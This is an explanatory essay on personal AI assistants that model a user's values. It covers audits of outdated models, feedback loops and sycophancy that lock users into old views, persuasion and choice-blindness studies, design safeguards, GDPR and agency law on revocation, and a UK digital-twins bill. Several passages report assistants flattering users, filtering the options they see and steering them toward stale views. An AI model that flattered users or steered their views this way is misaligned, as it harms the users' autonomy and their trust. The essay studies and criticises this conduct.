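An audit checks whether an update has removed the old view without damaging the rest of the model. For Ana, it could work like this:

1. **Hold out recent answers.** Ask Ana some questions that she also answered when the assistant first built the model. Keep the new answers out of its memory, prompts and training data.
2. **Find out which answers really changed.** Confirm each apparent change in later sessions, or the audit will blame the model for keeping a view that she still holds.
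3. **Score changed and unchanged answers separately.** If only a few answers have changed, a model that ignores every change can still get a high overall score.
4. **Count the errors that match her old answers.** Compare this number with what chance would produce. With five unordered options, a quarter of errors should match the old answer. On a rating scale, errors cluster near the right answer, so a better comparison is a copy of the model that has never seen her old answers.
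5. **Compare the scores with her retest agreement,** not with 100%.

Suppose the audit has 60 questions with five options each, and 20 of Ana's answers have changed:

| | Unchanged answers | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | 20 |
| Correct | 30 (75%) | 8 (40%) |
| Wrong, matches her old answer | – | 9 |
| Wrong, some other answer | 10 | 3 |
| Ana's own retest agreement | 85% | 70% |
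| Model's score ÷ retest agreement | 0.88 | 0.57 |

The model scores 38 out of 60 overall, or 63%, but we can't tell from this total what caused the errors. The separate scores show that the model does well where Ana's views are the same and badly where they have changed. Part of that gap arises because Ana herself is less consistent about the views that changed, but a gap remains after dividing the scores by her retest agreement. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an earlier set of digital twins with an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after the same kind of adjustment.

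If the 12 errors on changed answers were spread evenly, about three would match Ana's old answers. Nine do, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand audits, so the old view is still influencing the model. If only three had matched, the model would have dropped the old view without learning the new one, and it would need more evidence from Ana. The auditor should also ask the pre-update model the same questions. If the score on unchanged answers has fallen, the update has made the model less accurate about views Ana still holds.

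The wording of the questions matters too, so the auditor can use STALE's three types of question for each changed view: whether Ana still puts her career first, which job suits her given that she puts her career first (the old view), and which job she should take. A model that answers only the first correctly has recorded the change but doesn't use it.

A developer who wants to test the software itself should run the audit on many users, because 20 changed answers from one person can reveal only a large fault. Some of these users should have no changes, to show whether the system invents them. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar test with simulated users, about 10% of whom never change. In that test, each changed preference is relevant in at least three later sessions, because an assistant can't show that it has dropped an old view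 if the subject never comes up again.

If Ana's model fails, the repair depends on how the assistant stores her values. It can overwrite a weight, rewrite the profile and any sentences that depended on the old priority, or move outdated memories out of the prompt. For a fine-tuned model, the safest repair is to discard the adapter and train a new one without the outdated records. The assistant then needs a new set of held-out questions, because a repair guided by the first set may have fixed only those answers.

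## Preventing the model from holding the person to old views

An audit compares the model with Ana's latest answers, so it will pass an outdated model if the assistant's advice has drawn those answers back towards her old views. Suppose the assistant has recorded that Ana puts her career first, so it shows her mostly ambitious jobs. She picks one because those are mostly what she sees, and the assistant stores her choice as new evidence that she puts her career first.

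This loop can corrupt the evidence even if it never changes Ana's mind. Say her career weight has fallen to 0.2 while the model still has 0.5. Call *s* the share of the evidence that reflects the assistant's selection of jobs instead of her own priorities:

evidence = *s* × model's weight + (1 − *s*) × Ana's weight

With *s* at 0.5, Ana's choices suggest a weight of 0.35. If the assistant puts that weight into its moving average, each update closes λ(1 − *s*) of the gap between the model's weight and Ana's, instead of λ. With λ at 0.3, the model's weight falls below 0.39, where the assistant starts to recommend job B, after two updates if *s* is 0, three if *s* is 0.5, eight if *s* is 0.8, and never if *s* is 1.

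The damage is greater if the advice also changes what Ana values.

### How an assistant could pull someone back

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a mathematical model of this effect. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, simulated 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, *V*. A second list, *M*, is the assistant's model of those values, and a third, *E*, is the set of values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. At each time step, the assistant and the person both update:

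- new *M* = (1 − λ) × *M* + λ × *V*
- new *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + pull of neighbours + random change

The first line is the familiar moving average. In the second, α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record of them, and *w* is how quickly the person learns from the world. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but they accept that the name is unusual and that α measures a type of influence. By default, α and λ are both 0.1, *w* is 0.05, and the world moves by 0.002 per step.

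If the world keeps moving in one direction, the person and the model end up following it at fixed distances. Leaving out neighbours and random changes, the person's distance works out like this:

1. The model trails the person by 0.002/λ, the usual lag of a moving average, which is 0.02.
2. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by α × 0.02, or 0.002 per step.
3. To keep up with the world, the person has to learn enough to move 0.004 per step, half of it to cancel the pull.
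4. Learning moves the person by *w* times their distance from the world, so that distance must be 0.004/0.05 = 0.08.

Without the assistant's influence, the distance would be 0.002/0.05 = 0.04. In general, calling the speed of the world *v*:

person's lag = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

The ratio of the assistant's influence to the learning rate λ determines how much harm the assistant does. A low λ protects the model from noise but also makes the pull toward the person's old views more harmful.

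The same equations show how long a person takes to adapt to a sudden change in the world. The table treats time as continuous, as the researchers do in their analysis, and again leaves out neighbours and random changes.

| Influence (α) | Learning rate (λ) | Lag in a steadily changing world | Steps to close 90% of the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 98 |
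| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 287 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 93 |

The simulations of the whole population show the same pattern, with recovery times rising sharply when α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1. In one 150-step run with a large shock at step 30, people with α at 0.5 were still far from the new conditions at the end. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped, but their own proof of stability implies that lock-in in this model is long but temporary, because the gap always closes eventually if the world stays still after the shock. The table suggests that 120 steps are too few to see this happen.

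### The trust trap

People might be expected to abandon an assistant that holds them back. In the DeepMind model they often don't, because the chance that someone uses the assistant depends only on how well it matches them:

chance of use = exp(−γ × (distance between *V* and *M*)²)

With γ at its default of 5 and a distance of 0.02, the chance is 99.8%. The formula leaves out the person's distance from the world, so someone can keep trusting an assistant while both fall behind it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Ana would be in one if her assistant kept agreeing with her that promotion comes first while her life gave her more and more reasons to think otherwise.

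Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter and agree with users, makes the trap harder to leave. Tomašev and colleagues represent it by multiplying γ by (1 − *z*), where *z* runs from 0 for an honest assistant to almost 1 for a very sycophantic one. If the model has drifted 0.5 away from the person, the person has a 29% chance of still using an honest assistant. When *z* is 0.9, the chance rises to 88%, because the person no longer notices that the model is out of date.

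An assistant can also hold people to their old views by filtering what they see. In an extension of the model, the person learns from a mixture of the real world and the assistant's record. If the record makes up half of that mixture, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18, because the person is pulled more strongly toward the record and learns less from the world. Something similar happens when Ana sees only ambitious jobs.

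In another extension, institutions follow the average person's values. If institutions adjust at the same rate as people learn, the social environment changes at half its natural speed without AI influence and at a third with the default influence. People who are slow to change therefore also slow the environment they are adapting to.

### What the DeepMind model takes for granted

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in a steadily changing world, the total loss rises with every increase in α. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the record always trails the person, the assistant always pulls towards the record, and any distance from the world counts as a loss. They cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, but they assumed the pull towards a person's own past and did not estimate its strength from data.

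The loss is also small at the default values. The benefit a person gets from acting alone is exp(−2 × distance²), which falls from 0.997 to 0.987 when the lag doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is much larger when the learning rate is slow or the pull is strong.

Tomašev and colleagues also assume that fitting in with the surrounding norms counts as success, so a woman who kept her principles while her country turned against a minority would score badly. They acknowledge that their model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change. The model makes more sense for Ana if *E* stands for what suits her own circumstances, since she didn't put family first to catch up with her neighbours.

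The researchers propose weakening the assistant's influence and raising its learning rate whenever the person's values lag behind changes in the world. In their simulations, when only the influence was weakened, the old record remained and later pulled the person back. No assistant can measure how far Ana is from the values that would serve her best, so, as the researchers say, it would need a substitute signal. One candidate is a major life event, which is already a reason to raise λ.

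The pull in the equations is also zero when the record is up to date, because *M* − *V* is then zero. A real assistant could still do harm by agreeing with Ana so often that she becomes surer of her view than she has reason to be.

### When a belief comes back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this false confidence. In its model, a person and an AI system each gather evidence about the same unknown quantity. In every round, each also hears what the other believes and adds it to their own evidence. The AI system's trust in the person is *a*, and the person's trust in the AI system is *b*. A trust of 1 means counting the other's belief as much as one's own, and a trust of 0.5 means counting it half as much.

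The trouble is that each treats the other as an independent source. Ana tells the assistant what she thinks, the assistant repeats it, and she takes the repetition as support. Each trip round the loop multiplies her original evidence by *ab*, so one piece of evidence ends up counting as:

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + (*ab*)³ + …

If *ab* is below 1, the sum settles at 1/(1 − *ab*). One piece of evidence counts as 1.33 pieces when both trusts are 0.5, and as 5.3 when both are 0.9. If *ab* is above 1, the sum grows without limit. Early evidence has also gone around the loop more times than later evidence, so first impressions come to outweigh everything the person learns afterwards.

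Qiu and colleagues prove that when the loop amplifies beliefs in this way, the probability that they settle on the truth is zero. When the loop weakens them, the probability is one. For any group, the researchers put everyone's trust in everyone else into a matrix and check whether its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is above 1. For one AI system and *n* people who don't talk to each other, the condition for lock-in is:

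*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 people, trusts just above 0.1 are enough for beliefs to lock in. For one person, *ab* must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. This condition is demanding, but a personal assistant could meet it. If the assistant accepts what Ana says, *a* is 1, and her belief locks in if she trusts the assistant's account of her more than her own experience.

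The theorem assumes a fixed truth, such as the distance to the moon. The weight Ana gives her career changes, so a loop that favours early evidence is even less suitable for tracking it. However, the theorem also assumes that people never realise they are hearing their own opinion repeated, and some will.

The researchers next simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, consulted an authority, and revised the opinion. The same model played the authority and had access only to the group's beliefs. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the group started out divided on whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals, with an average near the middle, and finished around 0.9. The simulation shows that the loop can operate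 in ordinary language, but it provides little evidence about how far real people would follow an authority, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust it.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on another website. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version, as the researchers had predicted. Among heavy users tracked individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops.

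Even a clear fall in variety would not show that the chatbot held people to their old views, because a group can become more alike when its members change their minds and move towards one another. To detect the kind of lock-in that threatens Ana, researchers would need to follow the same people's values with and without an assistant that remembers them.

### People who write with an opinionated assistant

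Experiments show that AI suggestions can change people's opinions without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

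People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as those who wrote alone, and an assistant critical of it had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Laziness explains only part of the change in the posts, because people who spent four to six minutes writing also moved towards the assistant's side.

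People accepted more suggestions when the assistant agreed with them, and they were less likely to notice its slant. Only 10% of those who shared its opinion found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The slant is therefore especially hard to notice when an assistant repeats a person's own views.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias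 before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI system while classifying tissue samples. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic policy when researchers first told people it was politically biased. Warnings probably work better with chatbots than with suggested text because people can discount a chatbot's arguments, but when they accept a suggested sentence, they have made the argument themselves.

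None of these assistants had a record of the person's past. The experiments show that an assistant can move someone towards a view, and an outdated value model would give the assistant an old view to move them towards. The experiments don't show how strong the effect would be for a view the person used to hold, or whether it would last for years.

### People who adopt a false record of their views

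Choice-blindness experiments come closer to Ana's case, because they give people a record of their own opinions and ask them to confirm it. In the survey trick by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, most people missed at least one reversed answer. Strong opinions offered only limited protection, as people missed 31% of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than others. In a Swedish election study, people detected no more than 22% of falsified political answers (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*).

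Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether a false record of people's answers changes what they think afterwards. They had 140 people rate political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants reviewed these answers along with two unaltered ones, and accepted 52% of the altered answers. About a week later, they rated the statements again. Their new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one for 41% of the statements where they had accepted an altered answer, compared with 12% of those where the answer was unaltered.

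People with weak opinions were more likely to accept a false record, and weak opinions may also change more easily on their own. A fairer estimate compares all the falsified answers with all the untouched ones, because the tablet chose at random which answers to falsify. On a 100-point scale, falsification weakened the original opinion by about 13 points within minutes and about 5 points after a week. A second experiment with 232 people confirmed the findings.

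Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the rest also had to explain it. When people accepted a false answer, their next rating moved more than when they corrected one. The difference was about 17 points for those who only confirmed answers and about 26 points for those who also explained them. When people corrected a false answer, their opinions hardly moved.

Memory can change too. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people had accepted a false record of an answer they gave, they later remembered the answer as the record showed it 68% of the time. They misremembered only 19% of unaltered answers.

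The effect varies between studies. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the method in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote, although the earlier Swedish study had found one. Participants in Argentina were also less confident about falsified answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily", but does not claim that the change lasted longer.

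An outdated record of Ana's values should be easier for her to accept than a false one, because she once held the view it describes. If the assistant tells her that she puts her career first and asks why, she will have good reasons ready.

### People who believe an AI system has predicted them

A prediction might affect someone even if the person never sees it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would leave box A. Whatever box B already held, taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking only box B.

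In the larger of the first two studies, 42 to 45% of people gave up the dollar when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, though no AI system had predicted anything. Only 15% gave it up when they thought the contents of box B were random. In a separate study with everyday stories, such as a job interview, predictions by a human expert had a slightly larger effect than predictions by AI, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

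In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For half of them, the system always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half, only one. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Much of the increase has a simpler explanation, which is that players who find box B empty every time soon learn to take both boxes. The players adapted to rewards that depended on the prediction, which doesn't mean that they came to see themselves differently.

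The same thing can happen to Ana. If the assistant predicts that she wants an ambitious job and searches only for ambitious ones, the best job on her list will be ambitious, and when she takes it, the prediction will look right.

### When holding on is worth something

Some pull towards earlier views can be good for a person. A degree or a political cause takes years, and someone who reconsidered it every week would finish very little. Other people also make plans around what Ana has promised. Tomašev and colleagues note that strong attachment to past preferences could protect people when norms change for the worse, for example when a society gives up protections for human rights. In their equations, the pull slows a person equally in following good and bad trends. An old record can also reveal manipulation, because a sudden departure from ten years of steady answers is a reason to ask what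 happened.

But these benefits depend on what the person has committed to, and a model biased towards the person's past views preserves habits and accidents along with commitments. Unlike Parfit's nobleman, Ana never asked anyone to hold her to her old priorities.

The assistant can respect a person's commitments by storing them separately from their current views. If Ana decides to finish an evening course and asks for support when she feels like giving up, the assistant should record the commitment, her reasons for it, and the date she wants to reconsider it. When she wavers, it can remind her of the commitment and her reasons, but it shouldn't hide the alternatives or treat the commitment as proof that she still wants to finish.

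### Ask before showing the prediction

The assistant should find out what Ana wants before it shows her what it expects her to say. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI suggestions stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating the ideas on the screen. An open question, such as "What matters most to you in your next job?", makes her search her own memory, whereas "Do you still put your career first?" gives her the old answer to evaluate.

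The assistant also has to save Ana's first answer before showing her its prediction. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. When the answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. Ana might have a good reason to change hers, such as the prediction reminding her of something she forgot, so the assistant should keep both answers, note which came first, and ask again some weeks later without showing a prediction.

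This safeguard is easy to apply and fairly well supported by evidence, but it only keeps one prediction from influencing one answer. It can't undo the influence that months of job lists have already had on what Ana thinks she wants.

### Date every stored view

A record that reads "Ana puts her career first" states an old answer as a current fact. A dated record, such as "In March four years ago, Ana said she would move abroad for a promotion," allows that she may have changed her mind. Each entry should include the date, her exact words, and whether she volunteered the view, chose it from a list, or accepted a sentence that an AI system had drafted.

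A date may not be enough, since participants in the choice-blindness studies accepted false records of answers they had given only minutes before. When the assistant shows Ana an old view, it should ask whether anything in it is wrong, not ask her to defend it. Strandberg and colleagues found the largest shifts among people who had explained a false answer, and almost none where people had corrected one. The assistant could also ask how sure she is, because the Argentine results suggest that low confidence may indicate a false record even when the person hasn't spotted the error.

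### Discount evidence the model produced

The assistant should give less weight to evidence that its own advice helped to create:

| Evidence | Weight in the next update |
|---|---|
| Something Ana says unprompted, or before she sees a prediction | Full |
| A choice from a list that the assistant didn't select | Full |
| A choice from the assistant's own recommendations | Reduced |
| Text that an AI system drafted and Ana approved | Little or none |
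| The assistant's own guesses and summaries | None |

The model should be especially careful about inferring a person's views from AI-drafted text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of the distortions in how readers saw them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Ana's approval of a draft therefore doesn't show that it expresses her views accurately.

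For her choices, the assistant can measure its own influence by picking some of the job adverts at random. Suppose the model's career weight is 0.5, her choices from the assistant's selection suggest 0.35, and her choices from random adverts suggest 0.2. Then:

*s* = (0.35 − 0.2) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.5

So half of the evidence from the assistant's selection is an echo of the model. Knowing *s*, the assistant could correct that evidence by subtracting the echo and dividing by (1 − *s*):

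(0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2

The correction doubles the noise when *s* is 0.5 and multiplies it by five when *s* is 0.8, so it is better to collect more choices that the assistant hasn't influenced. Random adverts will waste some of Ana's time, but choosing one advert in ten at random may be enough to show whether a problem exists.

Discounting also weakens the loop Qiu and colleagues describe, because it lowers *a*, the assistant's trust in what Ana tells it. If Ana trusts the assistant's account of her twice as much as her own experience, *a* must stay below 0.5 to prevent lock-in. Discounting everything she says would also discard her own evidence, so the assistant should discount only the part it supplied. Even then, if its advice has really changed her values, her choices from random adverts will reflect the change too.

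### Offer reasons against the recorded view

Before an important decision, the assistant could present the best case against the option it would recommend based on its record. If it is about to suggest job A, it would explain why someone in Ana's position might prefer job B. This could break a trust trap, in which neither Ana nor the assistant has any reason to question their agreement.

The exercise could also replace one kind of pressure with another. The writing experiments show that an assistant can shift people's views in whichever direction it argues, so regular arguments for family life might push Ana towards job B before she was ready to choose it. The assistant should save her own answer first, give the case for both jobs at similar length, and keep the exercise for decisions that are hard to reverse. It should not ask her to write the opposing case and then store what she wrote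 as her opinion.

For everyday decisions, the assistant can use a lighter method and include an option that the record would have ruled out. If it lists five jobs, one of them can be a post near her parents with regular hours and a smaller salary. Ignoring that option takes her only a few seconds. If she applies for it, the assistant should ask her what has changed.

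## Letting the person correct, suspend or withdraw the model

An assistant can date its entries, discount its own influence and ask Ana before it acts, but these safeguards all depend on its own judgment. Ana also needs controls that work when she disagrees with the assistant or no longer wants a proxy.

### Six powers over a proxy

| Power | What it requires | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
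| See what the model holds | Weights or text that Ana can read, with the source of each entry | Everything |
| Correct an entry | A way to edit the entry and whatever the assistant inferred from it | The proxy's authority |
| Overrule one decision | A pause before the proxy acts, and a way to mark the case as an exception | The model |
| Suspend the proxy | A switch outside the model that blocks its actions | The model, and the option to resume |
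| Revoke its authority | Cancelling its passwords and access keys, and telling the people who deal with it | The model |
| Delete the model | Finding the raw records, copies, backups and trained parameters | Anything the proxy has already done |

A product may use one button for several of these actions, but Ana will often want only one of them. After a death in the family, she might suspend the proxy for a month and keep the model unchanged.

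The person must also be able to overrule a decision without changing the model. Suppose her priorities haven't changed, but she turns down an ambitious job because she dislikes the manager. If the assistant treats this as evidence for a career weight of 0.2, with a λ of 0.3, the career weight in its model of her falls from 0.5 to 0.41. A second such refusal lowers it to 0.35, below the boundary of 0.39, so the assistant would now recommend job B even though she still prefers A.

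Revocation withdraws a proxy's authority to speak or act for someone. It doesn't delete the model, so the company can still use it to choose Ana's advertisements after she revokes the proxy's authority. If she only deletes the model, the software still has her email password and may rebuild the model from old messages by the next morning.

Trained parameters are the hardest part to delete. A company can delete an adapter trained on Ana alone. If it also used her conversations to train a model it offers to everyone, the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain that model without them. Regulators have occasionally gone further and required a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

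### What European data protection law provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some power to correct the data that organisations hold about them, suspend its use, or withdraw it. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it would not cover a value model that Ana ran for herself on her own laptop.

Most of the rights are in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*. Ana can ask the company for a copy of her data, and ask what it is used for, where it came from, and the names or types of its recipients. She can have inaccurate data corrected and add a statement to incomplete data. She can have data erased only on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim.

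The closest thing to suspension is the right to "restriction of processing". Ana can use it while the company checks an entry she disputes, while it considers an objection from her, and in two other situations. The company may then store the data but can do little else with them unless she agrees, and it must tell her before it lifts the restriction. She has no general right to pause an accurate, lawful model because she is having a bad month.

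How she can withdraw the model altogether depends on the company's legal basis for holding it:

- If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it at any time. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. She can then have the data erased, unless the company has another legal basis for keeping them.
- If it relies on its own "legitimate interests", she has no consent to withdraw and must object instead. The company has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. It must always stop using the data for direct marketing if she objects to that.
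- If it relies on a contract with her, she has to end the contract and then argue that the company no longer needs the data.

A company may keep the model on another legal basis after someone clicks "withdraw consent". Withdrawal also doesn't make the earlier use of the data unlawful.

The legal right to overrule a decision is narrower. A person can contest a decision and ask for a human to step in when a computer alone made the decision, it has legal or similarly serious effects, and the company justifies automating it by a contract or her explicit consent. Legislators wrote this rule for decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, so it fits decisions a proxy makes on someone's behalf less well.

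The law is also slow for this purpose. A company has up to a month to tell Ana what it has done about a request, and two more if the request is complex. That may be tolerable for a marketing profile, but a proxy can accept a job in seconds. When the company corrects or erases something, Chapter III requires it to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

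### Whether a value can be "inaccurate"

The right to correction covers only inaccurate personal data, and it isn't obvious that a weight such as "career: 0.5" qualifies. It is fairly clear that the weight is personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, and a weight that an assistant has inferred for Ana is an assessment of her.

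The same judgment makes accuracy depend on what the data are for. An exam script with a wrong answer is still accurate, because it records what the candidate wrote that day, so he can't use the right to correction to improve his answer. By the same reasoning, "In March four years ago, Ana rated her career 6 out of 7" is still accurate after she changes her mind, but "Ana puts her career first" is inaccurate if the assistant uses it to choose jobs for her today. Article 5 of the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data up to date where necessary, so continuing to use an outdated value model can break the law.

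Predictions are harder to challenge. If the assistant estimates a 70% chance that Ana will prefer job A and she prefers B, the estimate may still have been reasonable. EU data protection regulators discussed a similar example in profiling guidance they endorsed in 2018. A clinic's computer puts a man in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if he never falls ill, but he may add his own statement to it. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that such protection is too weak, and proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", under which companies would have to justify important inferences before relying on them.

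A developer can avoid most of this argument by letting Ana's own statement override the inference. She may misjudge herself, as some participants in the kidney study did when they rated how much each feature had influenced them. But if her choices seem to contradict her statement, the assistant can show her the choices and ask her about them.

Regulators disagree about whether trained parameters contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models don't store any. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, decided that this has to be judged case by case. It did not regard a model as anonymous if its purpose is to reproduce a particular person, and gave the example of one trained to mimic someone's voice. An adapter trained to answer as Ana seems to be in the same position.

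### Revocation in agency law

Data protection law deals with the record. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as brokers and attorneys, is the older model for the authority to act. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent, so courts might regard a proxy's message as Ana's own. The rules on human agents are still a good guide to the problems, because courts have spent centuries on cases in which agents kept acting after the principal (the person represented) wanted them to stop.

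Under the *Restatement*, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. She may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the authority still ends. The main exception is authority given to protect someone else's interest. For example, a borrower may give a lender an irrevocable power to sell the property that secures the loan.

Revoking an agent's authority doesn't automatically end the agent's power to bind the person who granted it, because other people may not have heard about the change. In the English case of *Summers v Solomon* (1857), a jeweller's manager regularly ordered stock from a supplier, and the jeweller paid for it. The manager left the job, ordered more jewellery in his old employer's name and ran off with it. The jeweller had to pay for that too, because he had never told the supplier that the manager had left. Similarly, under England's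 Powers of Attorney Act 1971, if someone deals with the holder of a power of attorney without knowing that the power has ended, the deal is as valid for that person as if the power still existed.

If courts applied these rules to Ana's proxy, one morning could go like this:

| Time | Event | Is Ana bound? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The proxy accepts job A | Yes, because it had her authority |
| 10:05 | She revokes the authority | The 10:00 acceptance stands |
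| 10:30 | A copy that missed the revocation accepts job C from an employer it has dealt with before | Probably, because the employer didn't know |
| 11:00 | She tells both employers | The earlier acceptances stand |
| 11:30 | The copy agrees to a lower salary for job C | No, because the employer now knows |

To get out of job A or C, she would have to resign or persuade the employer to release her. Revoking the proxy's authority protects her only from what it does afterwards, and protects her fully only once the people it deals with know about the revocation.

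### The UK's digital twins bill

In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, introduced the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) under the ten-minute rule, which lets backbench MPs propose a bill in a short speech. The bill would regulate software that holds personal data "for the purpose of modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person", and would include provisions on people's rights over that data.

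The bill's definition of a digital twin is still provisional. Onwurah's briefing on the bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, defines it as a replica or representation of an individual, created to simulate human appearance or "cognitive performance", with characteristics such as speech, personality and "values and/or preferences". Onwurah (2026) gives a wider definition in the press release, *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, where she expects the term to cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. Ana's three weights clearly fall under the wider definition, as would an ordinary film recommender. Under the narrower one, someone would have to decide whether a weighted sum simulates her thinking.

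The bill would ban creating a digital twin of someone without their explicit consent, using the standard that the UK's version of the GDPR applies to sensitive data such as health records. Children under 13 could not consent. The briefing proposes exemptions from the consent rule, for example for educational research and for people who have died.

The bill has made little progress. UK Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November 2026, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) does not include it among the 22 private members' bills listed for that day. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, judged it unlikely to become law without government support, as is usual for private members' bills.

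Onwurah's proposals focus on the moment a twin is created and contain no rule on withdrawal. Anyone whose consent falls under the UK GDPR could still withdraw it, but the briefing doesn't cover what should then happen to copies of the twin, models trained on it, or agreements it has made. The proposals also wouldn't require a company to ask for consent again after some years, so Ana's consent at 30 could still cover a model of her at 50.

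In 2025, her committee called for a right to reset the algorithms that platforms use to select content, but the government has not introduced this right. A reset might be more useful than a consent form to someone whose values have changed, because it acts on a model that already exists.

Laws on digital replicas elsewhere mostly protect a person's looks and voice. Onwurah cites French criminal law on deepfakes, Danish rules that give people rights over their face, voice and body, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which makes a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness their property. A proxy that writes plain emails in Ana's place might use none of these except her name. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, covers only voice and appearance, but it would prevent a living adult from licensing a digital replica for more than ten years at a time, a limit that would also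 suit value models.

### What the word "twin" hides

The bill takes its name from "digital twin", a term that some philosophers think developers should drop. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) traces the term to engineering, where it means a model that sensors keep matched to a machine. A car's dashboard meets this standard because it updates as the car moves, but a static 3D model doesn't, however precise it is. Most of the "digital twins" in survey research would fail too, since researchers build them once from old answers.

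Annoni and colleagues consider three things it could mean to call a model a person's twin. The model might give the answers the person would give. It might also have the information behind those answers and act consistently in every part of life, as one person does. On the most demanding reading, it would have experiences like the person's. They argue that current systems fail on all three readings because records leave out most of a person's life, separate versions handle separate tasks, and language models are almost certainly not conscious.

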